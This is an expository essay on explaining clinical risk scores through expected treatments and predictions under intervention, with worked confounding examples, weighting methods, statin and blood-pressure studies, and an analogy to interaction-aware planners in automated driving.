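The vasopressors in this case also show that the method is ambiguous. Doctors gave them because the man's blood pressure fell, which nobody could observe at hour 24. A predicted probability of vasopressors therefore combines the chance that a patient will need them with the chance that doctors will give them if he does. A 30% probability could mean that 30% of such patients develop low blood pressure and all of them get the drug, or that 60% develop it and half of them get the drug. Only the share of patients with low blood pressure who get the drug describes the doctors' policy. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024) defines a model of clinical policy more strictly, as the probability of each action given the patient's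 state at each stage of treatment. A forecast made once for the whole stay averages that policy over everything that might happen during the stay.

### Two patients with a 4% risk

An invented example shows what a user can and can't learn from treatment probabilities. Patients A and B both have a predicted risk of death of 4%, and there is one treatment that doctors may give.

- Patients like A get the treatment 10% of the time, and 4% of them die with or without it: 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 4% = 4%.
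- Patients like B get it 95% of the time. Of those who get it 3% die, and of those who don't 23% die: 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 23% = 4%.

| What the user sees | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bare score | 4% | 4% |
| The score with the action's probability | 4%, treatment 10% likely | 4%, treatment 95% likely |
| The score with a risk per action | 4% with treatment, 4% without | 3% with treatment, 23% without |

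The two patients look the same from the score alone. A doctor who is short of staff might reasonably decide that both can do without the treatment, which would be a serious mistake for B.

The middle row, which comes from Loreaux and colleagues' method, shows the doctor that B's 4% comes almost entirely from patients who got the treatment. But suppose patient C also gets it 95% of the time and has a 4% risk either way, perhaps because the treatment is a harmless routine. The middle row is identical for B and C, although B needs the treatment and C doesn't.

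The probability of treatment shows which action the score describes well, because it limits how far the score can understate the risk under each action. If r is the score and p the probability of treatment, the risk among untreated patients is at most r / (1 − p), because the risk among treated patients cannot be less than zero. For A, that is 4% / 0.90, or about 4.4%. For B, it is 4% / 0.05, or 80%. So the doctor can conclude that patients like A did well without treatment, but for patients like B the risk without it could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. The risk *with* treatment is at most r / p, which is 40% for A and 4.2% for B.

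Only the bottom row gives the two risks. To produce it, a modeller needs an outcome model that takes the action as an input and estimates P(Y | x, a). Multiplying each risk by the probability of its action and adding the results should give the bare score. If it doesn't, at least one of the models is wrong. B's risk if the doctor withheld the treatment is a causal quantity, and it may differ from 23% because of confounding.

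In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built displays much like all three rows for sepsis treatment and tested them, along with some others, on 25 physicians. Loreaux and colleagues had called this kind of test imperative but had not run one. The sepsis system finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and calculates every figure from them: how many died, how many got each treatment plan, and how many died under the plan the physician selects. Because all the figures come from the same 100 patients, the risks and action frequencies cannot be inconsistent with each other, as the outputs of separately trained models might be.

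The system also shows why the bottom row is hard to fill. If fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients received a plan, it makes no recommendation about that plan. Of 100 patients like B, about 5 would have gone untreated and about one of those 5 would have died, which is far too few to estimate a 23% risk. More records would help, but in general, the more consistently doctors gave a treatment, the more a score depends on it and the fewer untreated patients there are to learn from.

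### Combinations, order and treatments already under way

The sum over actions requires a list in which exactly one item happens to each patient. Loreaux and colleagues' thirteen treatments don't form such a list, because most patients in intensive care get several. Thirteen treatments allow 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and thirteen separate probabilities don't determine how likely each combination is. If ventilation and sedation each have a probability of 50%, half the patients might get both and half neither, or every patient might get exactly one. A doctor would assume the first, because ventilated patients usually need sedation, but the two probabilities don't include that information. Some of the definitions also overlap. Dopamine is listed as both a vasopressor and an inotrope, so a single infusion counts as two treatments.

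Order and timing are missing as well. In sepsis, doctors disagree about whether to give fluids first or start vasopressors early, but a patient who gets both counts the same in either order. A treatment on day 2 also counts the same as one on day 10.

In *FIRST-ICU*, Aikodon, Olier and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these problems with a joint model of seven treatments: two forms of ventilation and five drugs that support the heart and blood pressure. They trained it on 23,926 stays in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The model reads 12 hours of data, skips the next 6, and gives a probability for each treatment in each of the 6 hours after that. Before the output, a module lets the internal representation of each treatment draw on those of the others. Removing this module along with two other components lowered the AUPRC for all seven treatments, by 0.062 for the vasopressor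 phenylephrine but only 0.007 for invasive ventilation. Because all three were removed together, the gain may not come from the link between treatments. The model can use the fact that treatments go together, but it outputs a separate probability for each one, so a user cannot tell how likely a combination is.

The model's AUROC is above 0.98 for every treatment and hour, but most of that accuracy comes from cases where treatment doesn't change. Invasive ventilation began in only 0.4% of the prediction windows, while in 98% the patient either stayed on the ventilator or stayed off it. Aikodon and colleagues therefore also tested patients who had not received a treatment during the 12 hours of data but did receive it in the 6 hours of the forecast. The average AUPRC was 0.87 for ventilation and 0.79 for the vasopressor norepinephrine, compared with about 0.76 and 0.63 for guessing. Because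 everyone in this test received the treatment, it measures how well the model predicts when a treatment will start, not whether it will.

An explanation should still include continuing treatment, much of which Loreaux and colleagues' labels leave out. They count only the *start* of a treatment after hour 24. A patient who stays on a ventilator for another week has no new ventilation, so the correct forecast for ventilation is a low probability. A doctor could easily take this to mean that the patient's risk score doesn't depend on ventilation, when the low risk may depend on the ventilator staying on. An older scheme by Suresh and colleagues avoids the problem by predicting one of four states for each treatment: start, stop, stay on or stay off. Aikodon and colleagues use it in a second version of their model.

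### Whether the network uses the expected treatments

The 95% treatment rate among patients like B is a pattern in the data. The joint model gives no evidence that the network computed a low risk *because* the treatment was likely, which is a claim about the network's internal calculation.

The death head and the treatment heads all take the shared summary as input, so the death prediction can make use of the vasopressor forecast, but sharing the summary doesn't guarantee that it does. Each head gives its own weights to the numbers in the summary. Suppose that twenty of those numbers carry all the information about vasopressors, and that the death head gives them a weight of zero. The death head and the vasopressor head could both still predict well, but the death prediction would make no use of the vasopressor forecast.

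Researchers who study language models face the same problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists conflicting conclusions people have drawn from a successful probe, including that it shows how the network does its task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes have found much information inside language models that does not appear in their next-word predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that some of this information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by later steps.

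A treatment head is even weaker evidence than a probe. A probe is applied after the network has finished training, so it cannot have put there the information it finds. Loreaux and colleagues trained the treatment heads together with the rest of the network, which forced the summary to include information about treatment. Finding that information in the summary therefore does not show that a network trained on deaths alone would contain it.

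This gap does little harm to most users. A prediction depends on the practices behind its data whatever the network calculates, and well-calibrated treatment probabilities describe those practices even if the death head doesn't use the probabilities. In this sense, Loreaux and colleagues are right to write of the model's "implicit, learned assumptions". But the gap matters to an engineer who wants to know why the network gave one patient an odd score, or how it will behave on patients unlike any in the data.

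To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change its internal state and watch the output. The current tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into many components, only a few of them active at a time. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this tool to five kinds of networks that predict death and other outcomes from 48 hours of intensive-care data. Each of their 1,280 components covers a few variables over particular stretches of time. They then trained a selector to find the components that are enough to reproduce a given prediction. In four of the five networks, removing the inputs that their method ranked highest changed the prediction more than removing those that rival methods chose. The components describe what has already happened to the patient,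 though. To test for the influence of *expected* treatment, researchers would also have to find the components that forecast later treatment and check whether altering them changes the predicted risk.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) came closer to such an experiment in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, but the results were discouraging. In a model of health records, they found a component that responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the usual drugs for sedating a ventilated patient. They also altered components related to warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, to see whether the model would then generate patient histories with different results on the blood test that tracks the drug's effect. The changes were larger than those from altering random components in three of four conditions, but they were not statistically significant. Only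 21% of the components reappeared when they repeated the training from a different random start. Even a stable component might not settle the question, because expected vasopressors and expected low blood pressure occur together in the data, and a network could easily store them as a single feature.

### One model or several

P(a | x) means the same thing whether it comes from a head on the risk model or from a separate program, as long as both models learn from the same patients and are well calibrated. The choice between them depends on accuracy and convenience.

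There is little evidence so far for the usual argument for a shared model, which is that related tasks help each other. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that learning a treatment policy and predicting death in hospital together improved both. But that policy comes from reinforcement learning, which looks for treatments that lead to good results rather than copying what doctors do, so showing it beside a risk score would misstate the policy the score assumes. Aikodon and colleagues compare their joint model with three methods that handle each treatment separately. For norepinephrine, the joint model's average precision was 0.454, well above a convolutional network's 0.354 but barely above a graph network's 0.451. For dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, all three separate methods did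 better than the joint model.

A separate action model can be added to an existing score without retraining it, and can be much simpler than the risk model. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses decision trees, which sort patients into groups by a few questions and give the probability of each treatment in each group. A doctor can read such a tree and object to it, but could hardly do that with the weights of an LSTM.

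A separate action model may not match the outcome model. An action model for QRISK3 would have to learn from the same GP practices and years as the score. If it were trained on this year's prescriptions, it would describe what doctors do now rather than what they did in the data behind the score. Having both action models would be useful, since the difference between them shows how much prescribing has changed, but users need to know which is which.

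Aikodon and colleagues found how large such a difference can be when they ran their model on 12,603 stays in Amsterdam without training it on Dutch data. In the Boston records, 37% of patients had received phenylephrine and 4% dopamine. In Amsterdam, the figures were 0.2% and 27%. They therefore grouped the drugs by function, and the model still ranked patients well, with AUROCs above 0.90. But its probabilities of treatment were systematically too high, even though ventilation and norepinephrine were both more common in Amsterdam. An explanation that gave Dutch doctors those probabilities would have accurately described treatment habits in Boston rather than their own. A hospital can use such a mismatch as a warning, because it can compare predicted with actual treatment within weeks, long before it has seen enough deaths to check a risk score.

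### Which actions to include

The display is most useful for later actions that could change the outcome and that some patients are much more likely to get than others. It is less useful for antibiotics in Loreaux and colleagues' data, because 86% of the patients got them. Antibiotics may still matter a great deal, since a risk score could be badly wrong for a patient who is allergic to them. For a treatment that nearly everyone gets, one sentence about the whole model would inform users better than a bar on every patient's chart.

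The most important omission is the decision to stop treatment. Comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of life support often come shortly before a death in hospital. Using them as inputs makes a model look better than it is. In Sainsbury and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-IV, the AUROC for death was 0.914 with the first 48 hours of data and 0.975 with the full record, where such orders can reveal the outcome. Sivaraman and colleagues cut each record at the comfort-care order, reasoning that doctors were then no longer trying to maximise the chance of survival. But these decisions should be among the first later actions to model. A 60% risk of death may partly reflect how often doctors stopped treatment for similar patients, and a family deciding whether to continue would want to know that.

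Models also rarely treat discharge as a decision. *Combining Predictive Models of Mortality and Time-to-Discharge for Improved Outcome Assessment* pairs the probability of death with the probability of leaving within 48 hours, using two separate models. The pairing resembles Loreaux and colleagues' design, but it is meant to correct errors in the mortality model and to place the patient between recovery and death. The paper does not treat the risk of death as depending on discharge, although discharge would have endangered the pneumonia patients with asthma.

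Loreaux and colleagues hoped to extend their method to ordinary wards and outpatients, where care varies more and a score alone is more ambiguous, and to predict amounts of treatment instead of a yes or no. Few developers seem to have adopted the idea as a way to explain predictions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models published in June 2026, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. Most ranked the input features for the model as a whole, usually by Shapley values, and few connected the result to a treatment decision or to what clinicians do. Exposure to vasopressors, which counts as a fact about the patient in these rankings, was among the features that came up most often.

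## From what usually happens to what would happen under a given action

An action model describes what doctors usually do, but a doctor choosing between two actions needs to know the risk under each. Past records can mislead about that risk, because doctors' reasons for giving or withholding a treatment may also have affected patients' chances. In the invented example of patient B, 23% of similar patients who went without the treatment died. B's own risk without it is lower than 23% if doctors withheld the treatment from people who were already dying of something else, and higher if they withheld it from people who looked well.

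### A drug that seems to kill

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same illness, half severe cases and half mild. Doctors gave a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 4% to 3% in mild ones, a reduction of a quarter in both groups.

| | Got the drug | Of these, died | Went without | Of these, died |
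| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe (1,000) | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild (1,000) | 100 | 3 (3%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| All (2,000) | 1,000 | 273 (27.3%) | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) |

If doctors had given the drug to everybody, 300 severe and 30 mild patients would have died, which is 330 of 2,000, or 16.5%. If they had given it to nobody, 400 severe and 40 mild patients would have died, which is 440 of 2,000, or 22%. A reader who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the drug more than triples the risk of death.

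The 27.3% and the 16.5% are both averages of the same two risks with the drug, 30% for severe cases and 3% for the others. Among patients who got the drug, 90% were severe cases, so the average is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 3% = 27.3%. Among all patients, only half were severe cases, so the average is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 3% = 16.5%. Among patients who didn't get the drug, 10% were severe cases, so their average risk is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%. With the half-severe mix of all patients, the risk without the drug becomes 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%. This is a simple case of confounding, because severity makes both the drug and death more likely.

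The 27.3% would still be the right figure for an insurer who knows only that a doctor chose the drug, because that choice is evidence that the case is severe. But the doctor can't use that figure to decide whether to give the drug, because giving it to a patient with a mild case doesn't make the case severe.

A model that includes severity as an input would avoid this mistake, because its predictions would compare 30% with 40%, or 3% with 4%. The mistake arises when doctors acted on something the model leaves out, such as the earlier diagnosis of hypertension, which PREDICT has no field for.

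### What the data must satisfy

A *prediction under intervention* is the outcome to expect if somebody takes a given action, whatever they would otherwise have done. Let Yᵃ be the outcome that a patient with characteristics x would have under action a. The prediction is P(Yᵃ | x), while the records show P(Y | x, a), the risk among such patients who happened to receive a. Some researchers call this kind of prediction "counterfactual", but *Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023) avoids that name because the outcome is still in the future when the doctor needs the prediction, so nothing is contrary to fact.

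Records can replace the missing experiment only if three conditions hold. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) lists them as ignorability, positivity and consistency.

Ignorability means that the action and the outcome have no unmeasured common causes. Among patients who look alike in the data, those who got the drug must have been no sicker to begin with than those who didn't. This condition is hard to meet, and adjusting for a rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose the hospital's records mislabel a random 10% of patients, listing some severe cases as mild and some mild cases as severe. An analyst who adjusts for the recorded label gets a risk of 23.1% with the drug and 13.2% without it, so the drug still looks harmful.

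Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of each action. If doctors had given the drug to every severe case, the records would contain no evidence for the 40%, just as the pneumonia records contained none for the risk at home. A model would still produce a figure for such patients, but that figure would come from the model's assumptions about the shape of the curve. Luijken and colleagues point out that positivity is a stricter requirement for prediction than for a study of average effects, because every option must have been available to patients with every combination of the model's inputs.

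Consistency requires a well-defined action. "Got the drug" has to mean the same thing in the records as it will for the next patient, including dose and duration. "Lose weight" fails this test because people can lose weight through diet, exercise or cancer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out a related difficulty, that people who respond to a prediction often have discretion over how they do so.

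An analyst can look for failures of positivity in the data by counting. No count will reveal a common cause that nobody recorded.

### Two ways to get the right numbers

*Standardisation* estimates the risk in each group separately and then averages over the groups in the proportions found in the whole population. If s stands for severity,

P(Yᵃ) = Σₛ P(s) · P(Y | a, s)

This calculation gave 16.5% with the drug and 22% without it. The misleading figures come from the same sum with P(s) replaced by P(s | a), the proportions among those who received the action.

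*Inverse-probability weighting* keeps each patient's outcome but changes how much she counts. Her weight is 1 divided by the probability, given her severity, of the action she received. The 900 severe cases who got the drug had a 90% chance of getting it, so each counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 patients. Together they represent 1,000 severe cases, with 270 / 0.9 = 300 deaths. The 100 mild cases who got it had a 10% chance, so each counts as ten, and together they represent 1,000 mild cases, with 30 deaths. The weighted total is 330 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 16.5% again.

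Among patients who did not get the drug, only 100 had severe cases. Each of these counts as ten, which turns 40 deaths into 400. The 900 mild cases count as 1.11 each, which turns 36 deaths into 40. The weighted total is 440 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 22%.

Standardisation needs a good model of the outcome, while weighting needs a good model of the action, from which the weights are calculated. This action model is like those in the previous section, except that it must include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, even facts that the finished tool will never use. Luijken and colleagues note that developers choose a tool's inputs for their predictive value and availability at the bedside, without considering confounding. In the example, a tool without a field for severity could correctly give every patient the same predictions, 16.5% with the drug and 22% without,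 but only if the developers knew the severity of each patient whose data they used to build it.

Large weights make the estimate sensitive to individual outcomes. Only three mild cases died after getting the drug, and a fourth death would have raised the estimate from 16.5% to 17%. If doctors had given the drug to 1% of mild cases instead of 10%, only ten would have received it, and each would count as a hundred patients.

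### When treatment can start later

The doctors in the example decide once. A ten-year risk of heart disease spans many appointments, and "the risk without statins" can then mean several things. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* separates five quantities:

- the risk whatever anybody does, which is the prediction under past practice;
- the risk if the patient does not start now but may start later;
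- the risk if she never starts;
- the risk if she starts now, with later treatment left open;
- the risk if she starts now and continues throughout.

Someone deciding whether to take statins at all wants to know her risk if she never starts. Most existing models estimate either the risk under whatever treatment people like her usually go on to receive, or the risk if she doesn't start today. Both estimates can understate the risk of never starting, because some of the similar people in the data started statins later.

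Even with perfect records, ordinary regression cannot recover the risk a patient would face if she never started statins. Cholesterol in year 3 affects whether a doctor prescribes statins in year 4, so the analysis must adjust for it. But if the patient already takes statins, her year 3 cholesterol is partly their result, and holding it fixed hides the benefit of lowering it. The finished tool also could not use it, since nobody knows a patient's future cholesterol. Leaving it out confounds the estimate, because the people who stay untreated are often those whose cholesterol stayed low. Removing patients from the data on the day they start statins has the same flaw, because this method assumes that starting treatment carries no information about a patient's risk factors, according to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2021).

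Weighting can handle this because it can use year-3 cholesterol to calculate the weights without putting it into the risk model. Each patient's weight is now a product over the years. Take a woman who never started statins, although her chance of starting was 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 50% in the third as her cholesterol rose. Her chance of staying untreated was 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so she counts as 1/0.36 = 2.8 people, herself and 1.8 others like her who did start. In practice, analysts multiply this weight by the chance of staying untreated predicted from her first visit alone. If that was 90% a year, it is 0.729 over three years, and her weight becomes 0.729 / 0.36 = 2.0. These "stabilised" weights vary less, and they suffice because the risk model already includes the first-visit data. A model of the outcome under each course of treatment, fitted with such weights,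 is called a *marginal structural model*.

The 2018 paper first tested the method on simulated patients with one risk factor and two points at which they could be treated. Half the patients were treated at each point, and each treatment halved the odds of the outcome. In one version of the simulation, if doctors treated everyone whose predicted risk without treatment was above 40%, they would treat 29.2% of patients using the weighted model, 14.9% using a model fitted to those untreated at the start, and 2.9% using a model that ignored treatment. The simulated data met all three conditions by design, though, so these results show how much harm the problem can do and that weighting solves it under ideal conditions.

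In the same paper's statin study, the weighted model put 26.2% of the patients above the 10% threshold for statins, against 22.6% for a model that ignored later statin use. That correction may be too small. The weights used ten facts about each patient, such as age, diabetes and blood pressure, but neither cholesterol nor smoking, which doctors surely consider when they prescribe statins. In the weighted model, statins lowered the odds of cardiovascular disease by only about 10%, while trials had found a reduction in risk of about a quarter. Some of the gap may come from patients who stopped taking their tablets, whom the study still counted as users. The rest looks like confounding that the weights didn't correct for. If so, the true risk without statins is higher than the weighted model's estimate.

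Xu and colleagues took their 25% reduction from trials, so they did not have to estimate the effect of statins from the records. Their model multiplies a patient's hazard (the rate at which events occur) by 0.75 from the day she starts statins, and holds that number fixed while estimating everything else. Patients stay in the data after starting statins, so their reasons for starting matter much less. But the method ignores differences in dose, duration and missed tablets. Xu and colleagues think the real average reduction is probably smaller, which would make their correction too large.

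Even so, it raised the share of people aged 40 to 85 above the 10% threshold only from 55.6% to 57.1% for men and from 33.5% to 34.8% for women. Among the 50-year-old men in the test data, it moved 114 across the threshold, of whom 55 later had a cardiovascular event and 59 did not.

To test predictions of the risk without statins, Xu and colleagues had to calculate what would have happened to patients who started statins if they had not. If the hazard is constant, a man who started statins after four years and had a heart attack after eight is counted as having had it after seven, because his four years on statins carried only as much risk as three years without them. This calculation assumes that statins reduce risk by 25%, so the test could not show whether that figure was wrong. Results were similar for the 463,017 patients in the test data who never started statins, but they are a selected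 group. In a commentary published with the paper, *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) call the approach pragmatic and promising. That seems fair for statins, for which good trials exist.

### Deciding again every hour

A doctor who decides against an action today can usually change her mind tomorrow, so the prediction has to specify what happens after today's decision. Luijken and colleagues do this for women with high-risk pregnancies who are in labour and may need a caesarean. They argue that developers should start with a *prediction estimand*, an exact statement of what they want to predict. It specifies the population, the moments at which doctors will use the model, the options at those moments, the outcome and its time frame, and the inputs. In their example, the outcome is death or intensive care for mother or baby within 72 hours of the start of labour.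 Four of their seven estimands apply to a single decision at the start of labour.

| Option at the start of labour | Care assumed afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Caesarean now | Nothing left to decide |
| Vaginal delivery only | No caesarean, whatever happens |
| Vaginal delivery for the next hour | Whatever doctors in the training data usually did |
| Caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate is abnormal | The stated rule (below 110 beats a minute for three minutes, or above 160) |

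The risk under "vaginal delivery only" does not depend on any hospital's habits. But no hospital would follow that plan once a baby was in distress, so the records would contain very few women to estimate the risk from. "Vaginal delivery for the next hour" is much closer to the choice that the woman and her doctors face. However, it fixes only the first hour, and the predicted risk still depends on what the hospitals in the training data did after that. A hospital that is quicker to operate would need a different number. A prediction under intervention can therefore still assume a policy for the steps that follow the intervention.

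The heart-rate rule is a compromise because it is both realistic and written down. It needs only one prediction because the doctors commit to the rule once, even though they check the heart rate repeatedly.

The other three estimands are for a model that doctors consult every hour. They apply to women who are still in labour without a complication, and they use all measurements up to that hour. One of them predicts only the next hour, so it doesn't depend on care given after that. It also misses harm that takes longer to appear, so Luijken and colleagues suggest predicting an early warning sign instead, such as a lack of oxygen in the baby.

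A more ambitious tool would calculate the best action at each step. Luijken and colleagues prefer to present the risks, because patients and doctors weigh harms differently, and doctors may hesitate to follow an algorithm's advice through a series of decisions. Their paper contains no data, and they expect these risks to be hard to estimate.

### Jane's blood pressure

Sperrin and colleagues did build such models, from the records of four million patients in British general practice. Their example is Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 17.68% if she takes blood-pressure tablets and 15.32% if she doesn't, the same reversal as in PREDICT. Fixing the effect of the tablets at its value from trials corrects the direction, giving her a risk of 12.79% with the tablets and 17.25%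 without them.

Jane starts the tablets and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. When the doctor enters the new reading, her predicted risk on the tablets falls from 12.79% to 11.05%. It should have stayed the same, because the first prediction was calculated for Jane taking the tablets. The model has counted the same benefit twice, because the trial effect already includes what the tablets achieve by lowering blood pressure, and the model then lowers her risk again for the reading of 120.

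One remedy is to keep using the last reading from before she started the tablets. Her risks are then 13.01% on the tablets and 17.54% off them at both visits. But that reading was missing for more than a third of the patients who were already taking such tablets when they entered the dataset. The remedy also becomes hard to manage with many treatments, because each may change several inputs.

For that case, Sperrin and colleagues describe each treatment by what it does to blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, and take the effects of those three on the heart from published research. They have to assume that a fall of ten points in blood pressure does the same good however a person achieves it. Fixing so many numbers in advance made the predictions less accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. Their final version restores the accuracy by using an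 ordinary model for the first visit and the causal effects only for changes after it. It gives Jane these ten-year risks:

| Jane's options | Ten-year risk |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 16.88% |
| Lower her body mass index from 30 to 25 by diet | 15.20% |
| Tablets that bring her blood pressure to 130 | 13.49% |
| Statins | 12.64% |
| Tablets that bring her blood pressure to 120 | 10.74% |

These figures are only as accurate as the published treatment effects behind them. The main tests assume those effects are correct, much as Xu and colleagues did. Sperrin and colleagues also tried a test without that assumption, weighting the patients who kept to one course of treatment. The model appeared miscalibrated, but a small number of patients carried most of the weight, which is a failure of positivity. When they estimated treatment effects under the same assumptions, the results were in the wrong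 direction, which suggests confounding that they could not remove using the records. Records on four million people, with nearly all the inputs of the latest QRISK model, were not enough to show that these treatments help. Trials can supply the missing evidence for statins and blood-pressure tablets, but a prediction under intervention from similar records would deserve much less trust for an action that nobody has tested in a trial.

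### A car that plans around other drivers

The user of a prediction can also be a machine. The planner in an automated car chooses a path several seconds ahead, using a forecast of where other cars will go. If the forecast ignores the car's own plan, it won't show other drivers making room in response. In dense traffic the car may then find no safe gap and stop, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

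Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, therefore trained a network to predict what other drivers will do if one vehicle takes a given path. They used 19 million recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a developer of automated cars. In their method, called *conditional behaviour prediction*, they picked one vehicle in each scene, gave the network the path it actually took over the next 15 seconds, and trained the network to predict the paths of the others. On more than eight million pairs of vehicles, giving the network one vehicle's future path reduced its average error in predicting the other's by 10%, from 3.486 to 3.142.

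Some of that improvement doesn't help a planner, for the same reason that the 27.3% doesn't help the doctor. The drivers in the recordings were reacting to one another. Suppose that when a car wants to enter a roundabout, the driver already in it yields 70% of the time, and that people enter only once they see the other car slow down. In every recording of a car entering, the other driver yielded. A network trained on these recordings would correctly learn that when a car enters, the other driver always yields. If a planner relied on this and entered without waiting for the other car to slow down, 30% of the time the other driver wouldn't yield.

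Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, illustrate the problem with a roundabout like this one and then give the general form. Let h be the other driver's path and r the path of the planner's own car, and split both into short time steps t. If the next move of each car depends only on what both have done so far, then

P(h | r) ∝ Πₜ P(hₜ | past) · P(rₜ | past)

P(h | do(r)) = Πₜ P(hₜ | past)

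The first line treats the plan as an observation. The factor P(rₜ | past) is the probability that a human in the planner's seat would have made that move, and it gives more weight to paths of the other driver that would have made the move sensible. The second line is the prediction under intervention, where "do" means that the planner carries out r whatever the other driver does. The planner's moves are then not evidence about anyone, so the factor disappears. Inverse-probability weighting removes the same factor by dividing by it.

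Tang and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of two cars approaching a crossing point from 15 metres away, using a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres a second and the robot's at 5, so the robot would normally have given way, but its plan was to accelerate hard. The conditional forecast was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes kept going, and when they did yield, they braked much later than forecast.

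They also found a way to detect the problem in a trained network. What a car does four seconds from now cannot affect how another driver moves now, so in a prediction under intervention the later part of the car's plan should not help to predict the near future. They tested Trajectron++, a leading network at the time, on real traffic. They divided the car's six-second plan into three parts and used Shapley values to measure how much each part helped to predict the first two seconds. The two later parts each contributed about a third as much as the first (0.0049 and 0.0044 against 0.0148). When they stopped the network from receiving the whole plan in advance, the later parts' contributions fell to zero.

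Closing the channel also made the network look worse on one of the usual accuracy measures. Conditioning on the plan improved the fit to the recorded paths by 13.4% with the channel open but only 4.8% with it closed. A benchmark based on this measure would give the higher rank to the network that is more dangerous to plan with. However, the results varied widely between scenes, and Tang and colleagues did not test how the error would affect a car on the road. Passing their test is also only a minimum requirement. If human drivers respond to a nod or a wave that the sensors miss, their early moves are still evidence of the other driver's intentions in a way that a planner's moves are not.

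Early planners used conditional prediction directly. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that generates 10 to 30 candidate paths, feeds each one to a network that forecasts the other cars' reactions, and scores the results. Some newer systems instead simulate traffic step by step, so that each simulated driver can react only to what has already happened. Tolstaya and colleagues considered that approach in 2021 and rejected it, partly because small errors accumulate from step to step.

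Better driver models have reduced that problem. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, compared two ways of learning a simulated driver from recordings of roundabouts, junctions and merges. After ten seconds, 10.61% of the simulated vehicles had collided with plain imitation of single moves, compared with 0.65% with a method that also infers drivers' goals and trains the model in simulation. The learned model drove every car in this test, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would react to a plan that no human would have chosen.

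*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built at Bosch and the University of Freiburg. It uses a network that predicts every vehicle's next short movement from everything that has happened so far. After each step, the system replaces the predicted movement of its own car with the planned one and continues. The paper calls this "exact conditioning", but it is the intervention in Tang and colleagues' second formula. Exact conditioning would also have to give more weight to futures in which a human would have chosen the plan. Tang and colleagues had noticed the same substitution in earlier systems, whose designers wanted the conditional forecast but found it too hard to compute. They overwrote the car's moves as an approximation, which is better for planning than the forecast they wanted.

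Distelzweig and colleagues run this forecast once for each broad intention, such as merging early or staying in lane, and then adjust the path in detail without rerunning the forecast. They assume that other drivers react to the intention and not to the exact path, and they penalise paths that stray far from the one used for the forecast. The system set new records on nuPlan and interPlan, two benchmarks that test planners in simulated traffic, with the largest gains in scenes where drivers have to negotiate. Until then, the strongest nuPlan planners that took other cars into account assumed that each would keep its current speed. Such a forecast cannot overestimate how readily other drivers will give way, because it leaves out their reactions.

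## Explaining a prediction with simulated futures

Some newer traffic planners simulate every car one step at a time. Generative models of medical records work similarly, but they simulate the doctors along with the patient. Each run produces a possible future record that includes the treatments. A risk estimate from such a model is still a sum over later actions, but a user can look at the individual futures in that sum.

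### How a model writes a patient's future

A hospital record is a list of dated entries, such as diagnoses, drug orders, blood tests with their results, and discharges. A generative patient-timeline model learns to predict each entry from the ones before it, much as a language model does with text. To simulate a future, it calculates a probability for every possible next entry, draws one at random using those probabilities, and adds it to the record. It repeats this until the simulation covers a set period, such as seven days.

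In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) built such a model from the records of the University of Tokyo Hospital. It has 146 million parameters, was trained on about 340,000 patients, and picks each timeline entry from a vocabulary of 17,995, about 9% of which are drugs. It draws drug orders the same way it draws test results, so it simulates the doctor as well as the patient.

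Let aₜ be everything doctors do on day t of a simulated future, and lₜ everything else that happens that day. If each day's test results come before its decisions, the probability of a whole future is

P(future | x) = Πₜ P(lₜ | past) · P(aₜ | past, lₜ)

The second factor is an action model for every treatment in the vocabulary. Loreaux and colleagues' network could predict the risk of death without using the predicted treatments, whereas a timeline model adds the simulated treatments to the record from which it predicts everything that follows. It may still give them little weight.

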